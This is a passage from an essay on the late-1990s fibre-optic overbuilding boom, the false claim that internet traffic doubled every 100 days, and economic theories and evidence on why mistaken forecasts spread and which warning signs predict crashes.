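In the mid-1990s the busiest fibres carried 2.5 billion bits a second, using a single colour of laser light. Wavelength-division multiplexing, which reached the market in 1996, sends many colours through the same fibre at once. Each colour carries its own data, and equipment at the far end separates them. A new kind of amplifier, made of specially treated fibre, boosts all the colours together, so the owner does not need separate electronics for each one along the route. Ciena's first system had 16 colours. By 1998 Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone equipment, was promising 40 colours at 10 billion bits a second each, or 160 times what the busiest fibres had carried a few years before.

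The top estimate for traffic on the whole American backbone in December 2000 was 35,000 terabytes a month, an average of about 108 billion bits a second. One fibre strand with Lucent's system could have carried more than three times that much. Traffic ran in both directions between many cities and peaked at certain hours, so the country needed many strands, but not millions of miles of new ones.

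TaoSecurity quotes figures that *The Economist* got from Odlyzko. In the four years from the start of 1998, the amount of fibre in the ground rose fivefold and the capacity of each strand rose 100-fold, so total potential capacity rose 500-fold. Demand rose fourfold, more slowly than internet traffic alone, presumably because the figure includes telephone calls, which were growing about 8% a year and still made up most of the total in 1998. Existing cable with new equipment at its ends could easily have carried the extra traffic.

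A builder who believed the 100-day claim would still have had reason to dig, despite the new optics. Internet traffic was less than a tenth of telephone traffic at the end of 1997, but if it had then grown 12.6-fold a year, total traffic would have risen about 1,700-fold in four years. Even a 500-fold rise in capacity would not have been enough.

In his Stanford talk, O'Dell said that UUNET had grown a million-fold in six years and should prepare to grow at least a million-fold in the next five. Its next upgrade alone required four times as many of the fastest lasers as the world could make in a year. He said his job was to have the capacity ready when UUNET needed it, and the sales staff were responsible for creating that need.

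### What the builders spent, and who lent it

Odlyzko estimates that American telecoms companies spent about $150 billion on the boom and that companies elsewhere spent another $50 billion on unneeded networks. He considers the roughly $100 billion that the American companies spent on long-distance fibre a waste, apart from some indirect benefits.

Odlyzko estimates that real investment in the internet companies known as dot-coms, which are often grouped with the network builders, was only $10 billion to $20 billion. A typical dot-com had a website, a few employees and perhaps a warehouse. Its shares might be worth billions for a few months, but it had few physical assets to lose. He argues that dot-coms were a success for society, since Yahoo alone was worth more than all the failures had cost. A bankrupt network, unlike a failed dot-com, could keep competing because it could still carry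 data, and its new owner could charge less than rivals still paying off construction costs.

The companies building the networks borrowed heavily. When fibre companies met for their annual conference in March 2001, the opening speaker at its executive forum warned of some $250 billion in doubtful loans for new fibre. Some of the lending was vendor financing, which Brunswick had also offered to bowling proprietors. The equipment makers Lucent, Nortel and Cisco all lent money to carriers that bought from them. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one of these customers, a new carrier called Winstar, which went bankrupt in April 2001.

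Suppose a supplier sells a carrier $100 million of equipment that cost $60 million to make, and lends the carrier the full price. The supplier reports a profit of $40 million. If the carrier repays $10 million and then fails, and the used equipment sells for another $10 million, the supplier has received only $20 million and lost $40 million on the sale. Many carriers failed within about two years of each other, so there were few buyers for used equipment. The loans had also made demand look stronger than it was, because a carrier without customers could still place large orders.

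Investors valued the suppliers as if the orders would continue. JDS Uniphase, which made optical components, was worth $181 billion at its peak in the summer of 2000. It began laying off a fifth of its staff the following April and later wrote off nearly $50 billion. John Ryan, a market analyst, called 1999 to 2001 "the drunken sailor years" because network operators spent tens of billions of dollars on equipment they did not need.

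### Falling prices and bankruptcies

By 2002 carriers were using only 2.7% of the fibre installed in the United States, according to figures from the research firm TeleGeography that Dreazen cites. The rest was "dark fibre", strands with no equipment sending light through them. The price of bandwidth had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years.

Prices were falling so fast that even very rapid growth in traffic did not help the owners. If traffic doubles in a year while the price of carrying it falls 65%, revenue falls 30% (2 × 0.35 = 0.7). If traffic had grown 12.6-fold in a year, as doubling every 100 days implies, revenue would have risen more than fourfold with the same fall in price. In the long run, that much traffic would surely also have slowed the fall in price by using up spare capacity.

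Some people denied that there was a glut. When the *Wall Street Journal* warned of one in late 2000, Brown dismissed its reasoning as superficial in *WSJ fiber stories off the mark*, published in the trade magazine *Lightwave*. In *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame* (Fordahl, 2002), analysts said in February 2002 that most long-distance routes were filling up rapidly and that few homes had fast connections. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) reported that manufacturers and their trade association expected a shortage soon. They had an obvious interest in new orders, but the routes may really have been filling up. A carrier installs equipment on only a few strands at a time, and those can be nearly full while the rest of the cable is unused. The carrier can start using another strand without laying more cable, so a full route did not mean that the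 country needed more fibre.

The analysts Fordahl interviewed blamed the failures on new carriers that had pursued growth at any cost. That explanation does not rule out a glut. Kevin Werbach, a former FCC official, told Dreazen that nobody had forced the companies to build so many redundant networks. Like the shipowners and bowling proprietors before them, the network builders seem to have thought too little about how many others were doing the same.

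Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12 billion of debt, then the fifth-largest bankruptcy in American history. WorldCom followed in July with the largest, after investigators uncovered accounting fraud that eventually came to some $11 billion. Its chief executive, Bernie Ebbers, was sentenced to 25 years in prison. Odlyzko thinks false accounts delayed the industry's collapse by about a year, as they had in the railway boom. Fraud alone does not explain the collapse, because Global Crossing, 360networks, XO and most of the other long-distance data carriers also failed.

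Level 3 survived, although its shares lost more than 95% of their value. In 2002, a group of investors led by Warren Buffett put $500 million into the company, which began to buy weaker rivals.

### Who used the fibre later

By the mid-2000s, Google was acquiring dark (unused) fibre to link its data centres, and American universities were leasing it for research networks. Video became a large part of internet traffic after YouTube opened in 2005 and Netflix began streaming films in 2007. Fibre lasts for decades, so much of the idle cable was still useful when this demand arrived.

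The builders were right that demand for bandwidth would become enormous, but wrong about how soon. If traffic had kept doubling every year, a carrier using 2.7% of its fibre in 2002 would have needed about five years to fill the rest, without laying more cable or improving its equipment. In 2002 Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers and a senior vice president at WorldCom, thought growth might fall to 40% in 2003. At that rate, filling the fibre would have taken almost 11 years. The million-fold growth that O'Dell was planning for in five years would take 20 years if traffic doubled every year and 41 years if it grew 40% a year.

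Cheap fibre probably also gets too much credit for what came later. New optics had already increased the capacity of the old cable 100-fold, so bandwidth would have become much cheaper even if nobody had laid new cable after 1997. The extra networks and the bankruptcies made prices fall faster and further. New users benefited at the expense of the builders' shareholders and lenders, who did not share in the later growth.

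In 2003 the Singaporean company ST Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, which came out of bankruptcy with most of its debts gone. Global Crossing's old shareholders received nothing. Level 3 bought the company in 2011.

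## How a mistaken forecast spreads

By 1998, when Coffman and Odlyzko published their estimates of internet traffic, most engineers at the large providers already knew that the 100-day claim was false. Companies and their lenders kept acting on it for about two more years. Economists and sociologists have proposed several explanations of how an error can outlast good evidence against it, which differ mainly on what the people who acted on it believed. Some may have trusted others who seemed better informed, some may have known the forecast was wrong and gone along with it, and some may have made a reasonable bet that failed.

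### Copying people who seem to know

An information cascade is a run of decisions in which people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even if everyone reasons perfectly. In its model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as an investment. They can see what earlier people decided, but not the evidence those people had.

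Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and each investor's private evidence is right two times in three. Anna decides first and follows her evidence. Ben sees her choice and makes the same one if his evidence agrees. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. If Anna and Ben both invest, Clara should invest regardless of her own evidence, because their choices make the odds 5 to 2 that the project is good, and contrary evidence would only lower them to 5 to 4. Dan, who decides next, can work out that Clara would have invested in any case, so he learns nothing from her decision. He and everyone after him should therefore also invest regardless of their own evidence.

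| Earlier investors, all of whom invested | Chance the project is good if your own evidence is favourable | Chance if it is unfavourable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67% | 33% |
| One | 80% | 50% |
| Two | 83% | 56% |
| One hundred | 83% | 56% |

Now suppose the project is in fact bad. Anna's evidence misleads her one time in three, and Ben then invests two times in three, so both invest with probability 2/9. They both stay out with probability 5/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree, their choices cancel out, and Clara starts afresh as Anna did. A wrong cascade and a right one therefore form in the ratio 2 to 5, and investors settle on the wrong choice with probability 2/7, or about 29%, however many of them follow. (The figure is 1/5 if undecided investors follow their own evidence instead of tossing a coin.)

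An investor who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33% of the time, and watching thousands of others would barely lower that rate. If 101 investors pooled their evidence instead, the majority view would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

A leader with slightly better information can make the group's decision worse. If everyone knows that Anna's evidence is a little more reliable than theirs, Ben and the others follow her even when their own evidence points the other way. The group is then wrong almost one time in three, because it uses only her evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) that a published forecast can do the same harm. They also mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority to avoid this problem. UUNET was in a similar position to Anna's,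 since outsiders assumed that it knew the traffic best.

People do copy in this way. The survey cites a field experiment in which professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices instead of their own evidence, and research on patients who turned down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

The cascade model fits a yes-or-no decision to build a network better than it fits buying shares. Unlike the people in the model, investors in technology can usually choose how much to invest, and if the amounts reflect their confidence, others can infer some of their evidence. Share prices also carry information, and they rise as people buy, which makes copying more expensive. Even so, Romano's *Informational cascades in financial economics* reviews models in which cascades form in financial markets.

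A cascade should also be easy to break. The hundredth investor in the example relies on evidence worth less than two people's private opinions. If someone publishes one contrary report as reliable as a single investor's evidence, the odds fall from 5:2 to 5:4, and the next investor uses her own judgement again. By this logic, the traffic estimates of 1998 should have greatly weakened the 100-day claim.

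Investors may have stuck with a mistaken forecast despite contrary reports because people count copied decisions as independent evidence. An investor who treated ten copied decisions as ten separate opinions would put the odds that the forecast was right at 1,024 to 1 (2^10) instead of 5 to 2, and one contrary report would hardly change her mind. Readers could have made the same mistake on a smaller scale with the Commerce Department's two statements of the 100-day claim.

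### Failing in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers even when they have good evidence of their own. According to lecture slides by Moreno de Barreda (2011), *Reputational Herding*, the key assumption is that able managers all see part of the same truth, while the others see unrelated noise. Able managers therefore tend to be wrong at the same time, when something unpredictable happens. As a result, a manager's failure looks like bad luck if everyone else failed too, and like incompetence otherwise.

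For example, suppose half of all managers are able. Able managers all see the same evidence, which is right two times in three, and the others in effect toss a coin. Two managers each choose whether to back a technology. Their employers assume that each used his own judgement, and later find out who was right. The table gives the chance that the employers would then assign to a manager being able.

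| | The other manager chose the same | The other manager chose the opposite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The manager was right | 63% | 44% |
| The manager was wrong | 55% | 22% |

In this example, being wrong along with another manager is better for a manager's reputation than being right alone. That result depends on the extreme assumption that able managers always agree. If their evidence were independent, a manager who was wrong would have a 40% chance of being able whatever the other one did, so being wrong together would not protect his reputation. Even then, managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model would have a reason to copy, except in degenerate cases, as Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*. An earlier manager's choice is evidence of which option will succeed, and a manager who wants to look right may make the same choice against his own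 judgement.

A hedge fund manager who stands apart from other investors can lose clients. Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to buy internet shares in the late 1990s. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) reports that clients withdrew about 25% of the money in his Jaguar fund in the last quarter of 1999, although Tiger had just doubled the notice they had to give from three months to six. In March 2000, just as technology shares began to fall, Robertson announced that he was closing the fund.

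Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed the Quantum fund for George Soros, bought technology shares heavily in 1999. The fund attracted new money, but he lost a great deal in the crash and resigned in April 2000. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) quotes a Wall Street analyst who said of both Druckenmiller and Julian Robertson, who had refused to buy technology shares, that "they carried him out feet first". Buying the shares did not save Druckenmiller's job, though Soros's firm outlasted Robertson's.

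In these cases clients punished managers for falling behind, but that doesn't show that other managers copied the crowd to avoid the same punishment. They might have bought the same shares because they believed in them or expected to sell before the price fell.

### Staying in until the last moment

In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, professional investors know that prices are too high and keep their shares anyway. Starting on a date they don't know, the price of a share rises faster than the company's prospects justify. Professionals notice this one after another, and none knows whether they noticed early or late. Over-optimistic investors keep buying, and they can absorb the professionals' sales until a certain proportion of professionals have sold, when the price collapses. If too few ever sell, the price collapses by itself when the gap between price and value reaches a maximum.

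An investor who is certain that a share is overpriced can still be right to keep it. Suppose a share worth $100 trades at $130, rises 5% a month, and would fall back to $100 in a crash. An investor who holds it for another month gains $6.50 without a crash and loses $30 with one, so holding is worthwhile as long as the chance of a crash that month is below about 18%. If the price has reached $200, he would gain $10 or lose $100, and the limit falls to about 9%.

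Each professional investor sells when the risk of a crash seems high enough to him. If these investors notice the error at sufficiently different times, too few sell at once to cause a crash, and the price can keep rising long after all of them know. Even news that contains little information can trigger a collapse, because it gives everyone a signal to sell at the same time.

Brunnermeier and Nagel tested whether sophisticated investors had behaved this way. They used the quarterly lists of US shareholdings that American law requires from any institution managing more than $100 million. Of the 71 hedge fund managers with records for 1998 to 2000, they kept the 53 whose main business was hedge funds. They defined technology shares as the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales.

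In the third quarter of 1999, the hedge fund managers raised the proportion of their portfolios in technology shares from 16% to 29%, while the proportion in the market as a whole rose only from 14% to 17%. When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, the figures were 31% for the managers and 21% for the market. The quarterly lists of holdings leave out short positions, which are bets that a price will fall, so Brunnermeier and Nagel estimated those from the funds' monthly returns. They found that the funds had used short positions mainly to bet against the market as a whole, and were still heavily exposed to technology.

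The managers also seem to have known what they were doing. On average they held 0.54% of a technology company's shares one quarter before its price peaked and 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter, and they cut their holdings further after that. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings would have beaten similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter, while copying their other holdings would have brought almost no advantage. If the managers had just been caught up in the excitement, they probably would not have been so much better at choosing technology shares than other shares.

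The study covers only 12 quarters, and the 4.5% result is statistically significant only by a loose standard. Brunnermeier and Nagel call their work mainly descriptive. The 53 managers owned about 0.3% of all American shares, too little to have driven the boom. But other institutions behaved similarly. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) found that institutions bought more of the new supply of technology shares than individuals did from 1997 to March 2000. Institutions then sold heavily while individuals bought even faster, as Abreu and Brunnermeier's model predicts.

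Some professionals were probably just inexperienced. Greenwood and Nagel compared mutual fund managers by age in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*. Around the peak of the bubble, younger managers held more technology shares than older managers, relative to the norm for their type of fund. They also bought after prices had risen, which older managers did not.

Investors can ride a boom only with assets they can sell quickly. A company that has buried cable between two cities can't sell it just before the crash, so this explanation fits the networks' investors better than their builders. But high share prices let the builders raise money cheaply, and some of the shareholders who supplied it may never have believed the forecast.

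### Overlooking rivals

The shipowners Greenwood and Hanson studied anticipated only about half of their rivals' response to a boom. Suppose a trade has room for 100 more ships and ten owners of equal size, and each owner orders enough ships to fill the room he expects the others to leave. If they all predicted one another correctly, each would order 10. If each expects the others to order only half as many as they do, each orders about 18, for a total of about 182. Two owners who made the same mistake would order about 133 in total. The error therefore causes more overbuilding in an industry with many builders, such as American bowling in the 1950s or long-distance fibre in the 1990s.

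The evidence from shipping is mixed. A master's thesis, *An analysis of irrational behaviour in container shipping*, looked for the two errors that Greenwood and Hanson had found among dry bulk carriers, misjudging demand and misjudging rivals. Container shipping firms also expected high earnings to last longer than they did. Heavy investment was followed by lower returns, as neglect of rivals would predict, but the link was too weak to distinguish from chance, and the thesis rejects that part of the theory. A single thesis on one market is weak evidence, but it suggests that the result for dry bulk carriers may not hold everywhere.

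It matters whether builders lacked information about their rivals or had it and didn't use it. Railway promoters in 1845 had to submit their plans to Parliament, so anyone could have added up the proposed miles. Lardner did something close to that, but most railway investors took little notice of the plans. Bowling proprietors in Los Angeles could count the alleys nearby but had no list of those that other investors were planning, so a public register of plans might have helped them.

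### Promises that people come to depend on

Sociologists have studied how promises about a new technology hold together the people who work on it. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that expectations give such ventures their momentum, especially before a product reaches the market, when nobody has yet shown what it is worth. A researcher promises a result, a funder pays for it, and a firm hires staff and orders equipment. By then they would all lose something if the promise were withdrawn, and none has much reason to examine it. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars formed in 2002, writes in *About the network* that early hopes in fields such as stem cells and nanotechnology often prove vastly out of proportion to the results.

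The claim that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days was true for a time in the mid-1990s. It spurred equipment makers and local telephone companies to work harder, according to engineers who wrote to Andrew Odlyzko in 2010. Managers kept using the claim to win budgets after it had become false.

The engineers described a similar misunderstanding about congestion. Those who understood data networks knew that the lines were mostly idle, but almost all senior managers were convinced that the lines were full. An engineer who wanted a new line might tell the finance chief that the network was 80% full and losing a fifth of its data, without explaining that this was true only of the busiest hour on one line. "Few people were lying, but many had incentives to maintain delusions," Odlyzko wrote. He calls the slow movement of facts through organisations "information viscosity". For instance,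 the managers of AT&T's internet division had not heard of the traffic estimates that the company's own researchers had made and publicised internally.

Promises also unite people behind technologies that succeed. Nobody would have built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway if its backers had waited until they were sure it would make money. The theory is therefore limited, because studying how a promise attracts supporters doesn't show whether it will come true. Hype can affect scholars in the field too. Brown, writing about biotechnology, describes both academics and participants as "buffeted between cycles of hype and disappointment", though he adds that this may be an exaggeration.

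### Stories that nobody checks

In *question about Internet traffic growth rates during the bubble years*, a message to a mailing list on internet history, Odlyzko (2010) called gullibility the principal cause of bubbles. He thinks investors fall for a "beautiful illusion" and stop being careful, and that the authorities who might restrain them are often among the most gullible. He wrote that during the internet boom, large groups of business and technology leaders first lost the ability to understand compound interest and then the ability to tell 2 from 10. Internet traffic was roughly doubling each year, while WorldCom was telling investors that it was growing tenfold.

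In *An undertaking of great advantage, but nobody to know what it is* (2020), Odlyzko traces the same credulity back to the South Sea Bubble, a boom in London shares in 1720. In December 1719 a newspaper advertisement offered permits to subscribe to a new insurance company, without naming its promoters or describing its plans, and several hundred people bought one. Two days later the organisers offered refunds and said they had wanted to show how easy it was to "impose upon a credulous multitude". Other newspapers reported the hoax, and most of the press ridiculed the new companies that followed, but promoters still announced 88 of them in June 1720.

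The hoax is weaker evidence than it looks, as Odlyzko partly concedes. A permit cost only a shilling, about the price of a dozen cups of coffee, and insurance was a growing business with real prospects. Cases such as the traffic claim and the railway forecasts of 1845 are better evidence, because investors committed large sums and could have checked the claims with arithmetic.

Odlyzko proposes an index that would measure gullibility while a boom is under way. It might include how many people respond to emails about forgotten inheritances, how much profit investors expect to make without effort, and how many new ventures are imitations run by promoters with no record of success. He thinks a foolproof method is unlikely. The index would need testing on booms that turned out well, because gullible investors sometimes make money, as they did on British railways in the 1830s. Odlyzko thinks credulity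 is probably essential to progress.

Investors learned from each railway boom, first to distrust sceptics and later to avoid ordinary railway shares, but they ran into trouble because the next boom differed from the last. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) instead takes from Odlyzko's work on the railway manias the lesson that greedy investors never learn. The success of the 1830s lines is hard to reconcile with that lesson, although promoters in that decade also pushed foolish schemes, such as trains driven by sails, or by rockets at several hundred miles an hour.

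### When high hopes are reasonable

The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argue that very high share prices can be rational when investors are unsure how profitable a new technology will be. If a company's earnings are certain to grow 20% a year, they will be 6.2 times as large after ten years. If another company's earnings are equally likely to grow 40% a year or not at all, the average growth rate is still 20%, but after ten years its earnings will be either 28.9 times as large or unchanged, which is 15 times on average. Investors should therefore pay much more for the uncertain company.

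If investors later learn that a company will grow at exactly 20% a year, its expected earnings in year ten drop from 15 times today's level to 6.2 times, and a price based on them falls by almost 60%. The price chart would look like a burst bubble, although nobody had made a mistake. Barbarino and Jovanovic use a model to make a similar point about builders.

Uncertainty can't justify every price. Ofek and Richardson calculated what investors must have expected when internet shares were at their peak. According to Brunnermeier and Nagel's slides on their hedge fund study, which cite the calculation, the prices implied that average earnings would grow about 3,000% in ten years, or 41% a year, even if the companies already had the profit margins of established firms. The prices also implied that investors would accept a return of zero throughout. The growth figure is an average for the whole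 sector, so it already allows for a few spectacular winners. The rational account also concerns only uncertainty about the future. The growth of internet traffic in 1997 had already happened, and Coffman and Odlyzko had estimated it in three ways.

A different defence is that booms are good for society even when investors lose. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth*, argues that innovation is always short of money because its benefits to society are several times the return to the innovators, and that manias make up some of the shortfall. Countries whose institutions tolerate manias may therefore do better. The argument depends on each boom's lasting benefits. Odlyzko, whom Harford cites, considers it debatable whether the benefits of the 1860s railway boom outweighed the losses.

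People also object that a boom looks foolish only afterwards. Critics of booms are often wrong for years, and later writers remember mainly the ones who were right at the end. In early 1999, Druckenmiller's firm bet that internet shares would collapse, but technology shares almost doubled between the end of that September and the following February. Odlyzko (2008) replies that checking forecasts can identify some technology manias in advance as certain to burst, without predicting a crash from prices.

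His reply fits the traffic claim, which anyone could have checked against known modem speeds during the boom. It fits electricity in 1970 less well, because no simple calculation would have shown that 7% growth was about to end.

### What would tell the explanations apart

All of these explanations predict that many people will act on the same wrong forecast, so the size of a boom can't show which one is right. But they predict different behaviour by the people involved.

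| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Cascade | Investors hold private evidence against the project, and retreat quickly after one credible public correction |
| Reputation | Managers of other people's money copy more than people who invest their own |
| Riding the boom | Investors know early that the forecast is wrong, and sell before the crash |
| Neglect of rivals | Builders forecast total demand correctly, but expect too large a share of it or too high a price |
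| Shared promises | People whose budgets depend on the forecast defend it, and equally expert outsiders doubt it |
| Gullibility | Private papers contain no calculation, and people lose large sums of their own |
| Reasonable bet | Investors write down a wide range of outcomes beforehand, and the project pays on average |

The fibre boom supports several of these explanations. AT&T's managers gave up the tenfold figure when Odlyzko showed them the evidence, so they had not been knowingly exploiting the boom. Their disappointment suggests that they had also come to rely on the story. Global Crossing is the most informative case. It gave its investors the correct growth rate and still built too much, so a false growth rate can't have been its main error. Neglect of rivals, or of the fall in prices that the rivals' building caused, is a much better explanation.

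A cascade does not explain the Washington State reactors well. When 88 utilities signed contracts for plants 4 and 5 in July 1976, Seattle's study had been public for six months and should have been able to break a cascade. The utilities more likely signed because they relied on Bonneville for power and for some of their forecasts.

The evidence from the railways is harder to interpret, because investors initially paid only about a twentieth of a share's price. A buyer in 1845 may have believed the promoters, or may have planned to sell before the company called in the next instalment. Share registers showing who sold in 1845 and who was still paying in 1847 would help to distinguish investors who believed the promoters from those who had planned to sell but were too late.

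## Which warning signs work, and when waiting pays

Investors during a boom rarely know why others believe a forecast, but they can look for warning signs. A sign is useful only if it appears more often before failures than before successes, so testing it fairly requires a sample of both, which histories of famous crashes can't provide.

### Comparing a forecast with earlier results

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, studied 210 transport projects completed in 14 countries between 1969 and 1998. For each project, they compared the traffic forecast that officials had when they decided to build with actual traffic in the first year of operation.

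Rail traffic averaged 40% less than forecast across 27 lines, and 51% less without two German lines that did unusually well. Road traffic averaged 9.5% more than forecast, but the errors went in both directions, and half of the 183 forecasts were wrong by more than 20%.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that rail promoters exaggerate because they compete harder for public money. In the explanations they collected from project managers and other researchers, "deliberately slanted forecasts" came second among the reasons for errors in rail forecasts but was not a main reason for road. The stated reasons may differ from the real ones, and the sample includes only projects with good data. Some of the first-year shortfalls may also have been delays, since traffic on a new line can take years to build up, as it did on the British railways of the 1830s.

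Rail forecasts did not improve over the 30 years. Danish road forecasts got worse because forecasters fitted their models to the years after the oil crises, when traffic had fallen, and kept using them after traffic boomed again. The error in these forecasts rose from 3% to 55% in about a decade. American utilities were just as slow to revise their forecasts, but theirs were too high rather than too low.

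Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend starting from a reference class, a set of similar past projects. The forecaster finds the range of those projects' outcomes, then asks whether there is any reason to expect the new project to do better. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed the idea, once helped write a school curriculum in Israel. His colleagues guessed that the work would take 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He saw no reason to think this team was better. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

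Checking how earlier forecasts had turned out would have helped railway investors in 1845. By 1843 six large lines of the 1830s had returned less than half of what their promoters had promised. The promoters' figures for the 1840s implied a 6% return. Cutting that in the same proportion gives 2.6%, which is within the range that the new lines typically earned. Investors did look at the older lines, but at their dividends rather than at how far they had fallen short of the promises.

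In 2005 there was still little evidence for reference class forecasting in transport. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had not found a genuine reference class forecast of travel demand, so their data show how bad ordinary forecasts were, but not how much the method would improve them. They also concede that a suitable reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) reports that forecasts for other types of project are no more accurate than those for transport.

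### Share prices that double

Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on financial markets, doubts that anyone can identify a bubble in advance. He argues that shares that have risen sharply do not, on average, do badly afterwards. To test this, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (*Bubbles for Fama*, 2018) found 40 American industries between 1928 and 2012 whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They counted a crash if the shares then fell by 40% or more from any point in the next two years. They repeated the test with lower and higher thresholds, and on foreign industries from 1987.

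| Rise over two years | American cases | Followed by a crash | Foreign cases | Followed by a crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any industry at any time | | 14% | | 24% |
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

A doubling made a crash almost four times as likely as usual in the United States. But Fama was right about average returns. The 21 industries that crashed lost 42% over the two years and the other 19 gained 46%, so the average was about zero. An investor who sold at the first warning would have avoided a crash about half the time, but even the industries that crashed typically rose another 30% over about six months first.

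Some other traits separated the two groups. In the industries that crashed, 34% of firms had issued new shares in the past year, compared with 22% in the others. Share prices in the crashed industries had also become more volatile and risen at an increasing rate, with the youngest firms rising most. Trading volume and sales growth did not separate the groups. Trading volume was high in both, and sales were growing fast before the crashes too, although fast-growing sales are the usual evidence that a technology boom is real.

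The 40 cases are not all independent, since eight of the 21 crashes came from two booms, those of the late 1920s and the late 1990s. Greenwood and colleagues also tested 11 traits, so some would have seemed to work by chance. After the strictest correction for this, no single trait distinguishes the American cases that crashed from those that didn't, though the steepening of the price rise comes very close. Several traits pass this test easily in the foreign sample, but many of the foreign booms happened at the same time as the American ones.

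Goetzmann's much lower figure, that about 10% of national markets gave back their gains after doubling, is compatible with these results. National markets are steadier than single industries, and a 40% fall counts as a crash here even if long-term holders are still ahead.

Price warnings also come late for companies that build things. The test first flags American software and computer hardware in March 1999, after network owners had spent two years adding capacity.

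Statistical tests of prices can also mistake a real change for a bubble. Central banks use one, called PSY, to detect prices that rise faster and faster instead of wandering at random. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated booms without any speculation, in which dividends grew faster for a while because firms were adopting a new technology. The test should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time, but it did so 93% of the time with one measure of price and 100% with another.

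Chen and colleagues then removed the part of share prices that productivity, patents and investment in information technology could explain, and ran the test on the rest. The adjusted test flags the internet boom only from December 1999 to March 2000, the month of the peak. It detects no bubble in the rise of AI shares from 2020 to 2025. They warn that the second result doesn't rule out a bubble, because a boom can itself raise investment and patents. The adjustment could then count money spent on unneeded equipment as evidence that prices were justified.

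### Technologies that attract bubbles

In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, comparing those that set off bubbles with those that did not. A bubble was more likely when nobody knew who would make money from the technology or how, when the public could buy shares in companies that depended on it, when people could tell an exciting story about it, and when many inexperienced investors were in the market.

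Radio showed all four warning signs. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Insulin saved children's lives, yet Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in it.

Their best illustration compares how investors treated one technology in two cities. The American inventor Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with twelve electric lamps in 1879. Wealthy local people who knew him financed his company and mostly held on to their shares, which hardly traded. In London, a separate company offered his system to the public, and share buyers had up to two weeks to pay, so they could speculate with money they did not have. British electrical companies registered £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882. In mid-May the value of the main Brush company fell by £600,000 in three days.

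Two of the checklist's four causes are partly true by definition, because Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only if inexperienced investors had arrived in large numbers and a clear story had circulated. The more useful test is whether the factors predict booms and busts of any kind. To check that the framework worked outside the original sample, they applied it, unchanged, to 30 newer technologies, including the internet and keyhole surgery. They also discuss technologies that did not produce bubbles although the framework predicted they would.

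Even a perfect checklist of this kind would miss some of the worst overbuilding. The utilities that ordered too many power stations around 1970 were old, regulated companies with conservative shareholders, and the forecast they relied on was a routine extrapolation.

A bubble may not be much of a warning if most important technologies have one. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) found bubbles in about 73% of the innovations it studied from 1825 to 2000, with larger bubbles for better-known inventions. Shares in the innovating companies still beat the market from the start of the bubble to its end, so investors who avoided every new technology with a bubble would have missed those higher returns.

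### How often technology predictions come true

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research group, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight reviewers to grade the forecasts. The reviewers judged fewer than half to be good and timely.

The economist John Kay concluded in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that the Hudson Institute had expected far too much change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living. Someone projecting past trends from 1966 would have expected too little change only in electronics. Kay also noted that automated grocery shops were technically possible but people did not want them.

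Wise (1976) got a similar result for an earlier period in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*. Fewer than half of the American predictions he collected had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical experts did little better than other people, and specialists in the field concerned did no better. Investors usually need to predict both a technology and its effects, and the predictions about effects were less accurate.

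A forecaster's success rate depends heavily on who grades the forecasts. The futurist Andy Hines reports on his blog, Andy Hinesight, a 67% success rate for forecasts that he and his colleagues made, and says that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his own. Hines was struck by how much lower Albright's independent panel had scored Kahn and Wiener. An investor who reads that a forecaster is usually right should find out who graded the forecasts.

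### The forecast of 900,000 mobile phones

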